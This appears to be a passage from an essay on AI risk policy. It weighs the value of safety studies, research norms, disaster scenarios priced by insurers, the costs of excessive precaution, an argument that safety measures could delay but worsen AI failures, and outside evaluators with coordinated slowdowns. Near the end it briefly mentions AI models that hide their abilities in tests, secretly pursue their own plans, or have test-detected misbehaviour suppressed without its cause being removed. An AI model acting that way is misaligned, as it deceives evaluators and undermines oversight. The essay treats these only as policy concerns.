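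These figures assume that the study gives a definite and correct answer. If Garfinkel is right that some dangers can't be studied, the information might be worth nothing. The same is true of a test that dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, since the official would do the same thing whatever the result. The danger may also grow while she waits, so she may do better to start inspections now and drop them if the study is reassuring.

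A result is worth less if nobody has checked it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight rules for the field. Researchers should register their plans in advance, report their failures, claim no more than the evidence supports and label conjecture as conjecture. They should also commission an independent team to try to refute any major claim about safety.

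In a pilot, Navaie looked for signs of such habits in ten papers. Nine seriously discussed their own limits, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. In a sample this small, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only rater. If the pattern holds, researchers in this field readily admit doubt but seldom have anyone else test their conclusions.

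Navaie also wants researchers to treat any chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively. If this standard were used to decide whether to build AI, it would come close to the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection would apply. It is more reasonable for deciding whether to announce that a system is safe, because a researcher who can't meet it can still make a weaker claim.

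### Imagining harms and assessing them separately

A study can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. To keep moving harms out of the last group, they propose having some people invent disaster scenarios and others judge them.

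American insurers already do something similar. Under a law on terrorism insurance, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner in Atlanta, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but these details allowed insurers to calculate an estimate.

For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story of a catastrophe. Experienced underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much damage it would do, and adjust their estimates as real incidents occurred. The agency would combine their figures into a revised estimate of the overall risk, publish it with the story, and start again with a new story.

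Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster can picture it easily, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of what they can picture. An underwriter reading the story for the first time may give it a very low probability. But if the writers produced 40 stories that did not overlap, and the underwriters gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the probabilities would add up to 0.4% a year. The method could therefore calm someone frightened by one vivid story, but it could also worry someone who had dismissed each story separately.

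Insurers have long records of explosions and storms, though, and hardly any of disasters caused by AI. Their estimates could be little better than the guesses Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. Publishing a realistic story could also help someone carry out what it describes. Navaie suggests that researchers who withhold dangerous details should list what they left out and explain why, and the agency could do the same.

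### The price of too much precaution

The harm from doing too much about a possible danger is easier to overlook than the harm from doing too little about a real one, because people don't see the benefits they miss. If biologists had made their 1974 pause permanent, people with diabetes would not have had insulin from engineered bacteria.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects society to regulate AI too heavily, as he thinks it usually does with technology, so he hesitates to push for more regulation. If he is right, even a sensible proposal could make things worse by adding to rules that are already too strict. But the pattern has exceptions, such as the late response to chlorofluorocarbons. Judging a particular rule by what it would do is safer than judging it by how governments usually behave.

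Precautions can also concentrate power. To enforce a long halt, a government would have to monitor every large data centre and punish anyone who carried on. Even a licensing system could favour the biggest companies if smaller ones could not afford to comply. Jonas's critics have a similar worry about him, because he discussed whether a well-meaning tyranny, perhaps supported by a "noble lie", might be needed to save the environment. Dinneen argues that the tyranny was itself a frightening forecast, which Jonas hoped would persuade people to change while they still had a choice. Franzini Tibaldeo also thinks Jonas mentioned tyranny as something to avoid.

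Even if they are right about Jonas, governments have used the fear of catastrophe to justify coercion, as India's did when it sterilised millions of people. But doing nothing could also concentrate power if one company or country built a superhuman machine first and could control it.

A precaution also takes money and attention from other problems. In the example, a government that paid for inspections when the risk was only 0.1% would lose a net £1.7 billion, which it could have spent on hospitals. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction has drawn much effort away from AI's present harms, but a £2 billion programme would still use money that could be spent on something else.

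### Whether safety measures could make a failure worse

Some precautions might even increase the danger they are supposed to reduce. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so the kind thing to do is refuse. They make a parallel argument about AI:

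1. AI will fail badly at some point. (They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people should not adopt safety measures for AI.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle whose conclusion they find highly implausible but hard to escape. Safety depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail. It also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes exceed safety by chance.

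They have identified a real possibility. If Greenblatt is right that OpenAI suppressed the misbehaviour its tests could detect without removing the cause, the company may have made it easier to release a more powerful model with the same fault.

But the argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that without safety measures, an early system is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people. With them, that failure would not happen, but a later one might, and it would kill a million. The measures reduce expected deaths only if they bring the chance of the later failure below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make AI that reliable, but they accept that their reasons may rest on factual assumptions that need investigation.

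The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city. They agree that someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. But they reply that with AI, a small early disaster might lead people to prevent the larger ones. Elsewhere they doubt that people could learn from AI's failures quickly enough to keep up, which weakens this reply.

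Some safety measures also differ from chalk. Handles fixed to the rock would help the woman climb, but she could also grab them as she fell, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that they might be a great idea. Persuading her to stay near the ground would be better still. The third premise therefore does not apply to measures that limit how powerful AI becomes, or how fast. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might even support a ban on some research or restrictions on hardware.

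### Outside evaluators and a slower pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

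Evaluators cost less than a slowdown, and a company can dismiss them if they prove useless. Like the study in the example, they could be worth having even at a credence of 0.1%, if they can find something that would change a decision and are free to report it. METR's report on Anthropic fell short of that because the company redacted much of the evidence. Evaluators could also give false reassurance if companies used their approval to justify releasing more powerful models and ignored their warnings.

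A coordinated slowdown would delay benefits for everyone, and each company would have to trust its rivals not to cheat, so justifying one takes a higher credence in the fear or good evidence that the slowdown would avert a lot of harm. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* says the main reason people give for a pause is that work on safety and governance could catch up. How much harm a slowdown averts therefore depends on what people do with the time. A year could help a great deal if researchers used it to learn to inspect a model's aims, but it might achieve nothing if companies quietly prepared bigger models to release when it ended.

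Companies and governments could start by having evaluators test AI models, and agree in advance which findings would trigger a slowdown, such as a model that hid its abilities in tests or secretly pursued its own plans. People who disagree widely about how likely the danger is could accept that agreement, because those who think it unlikely would expect never to have to slow down.
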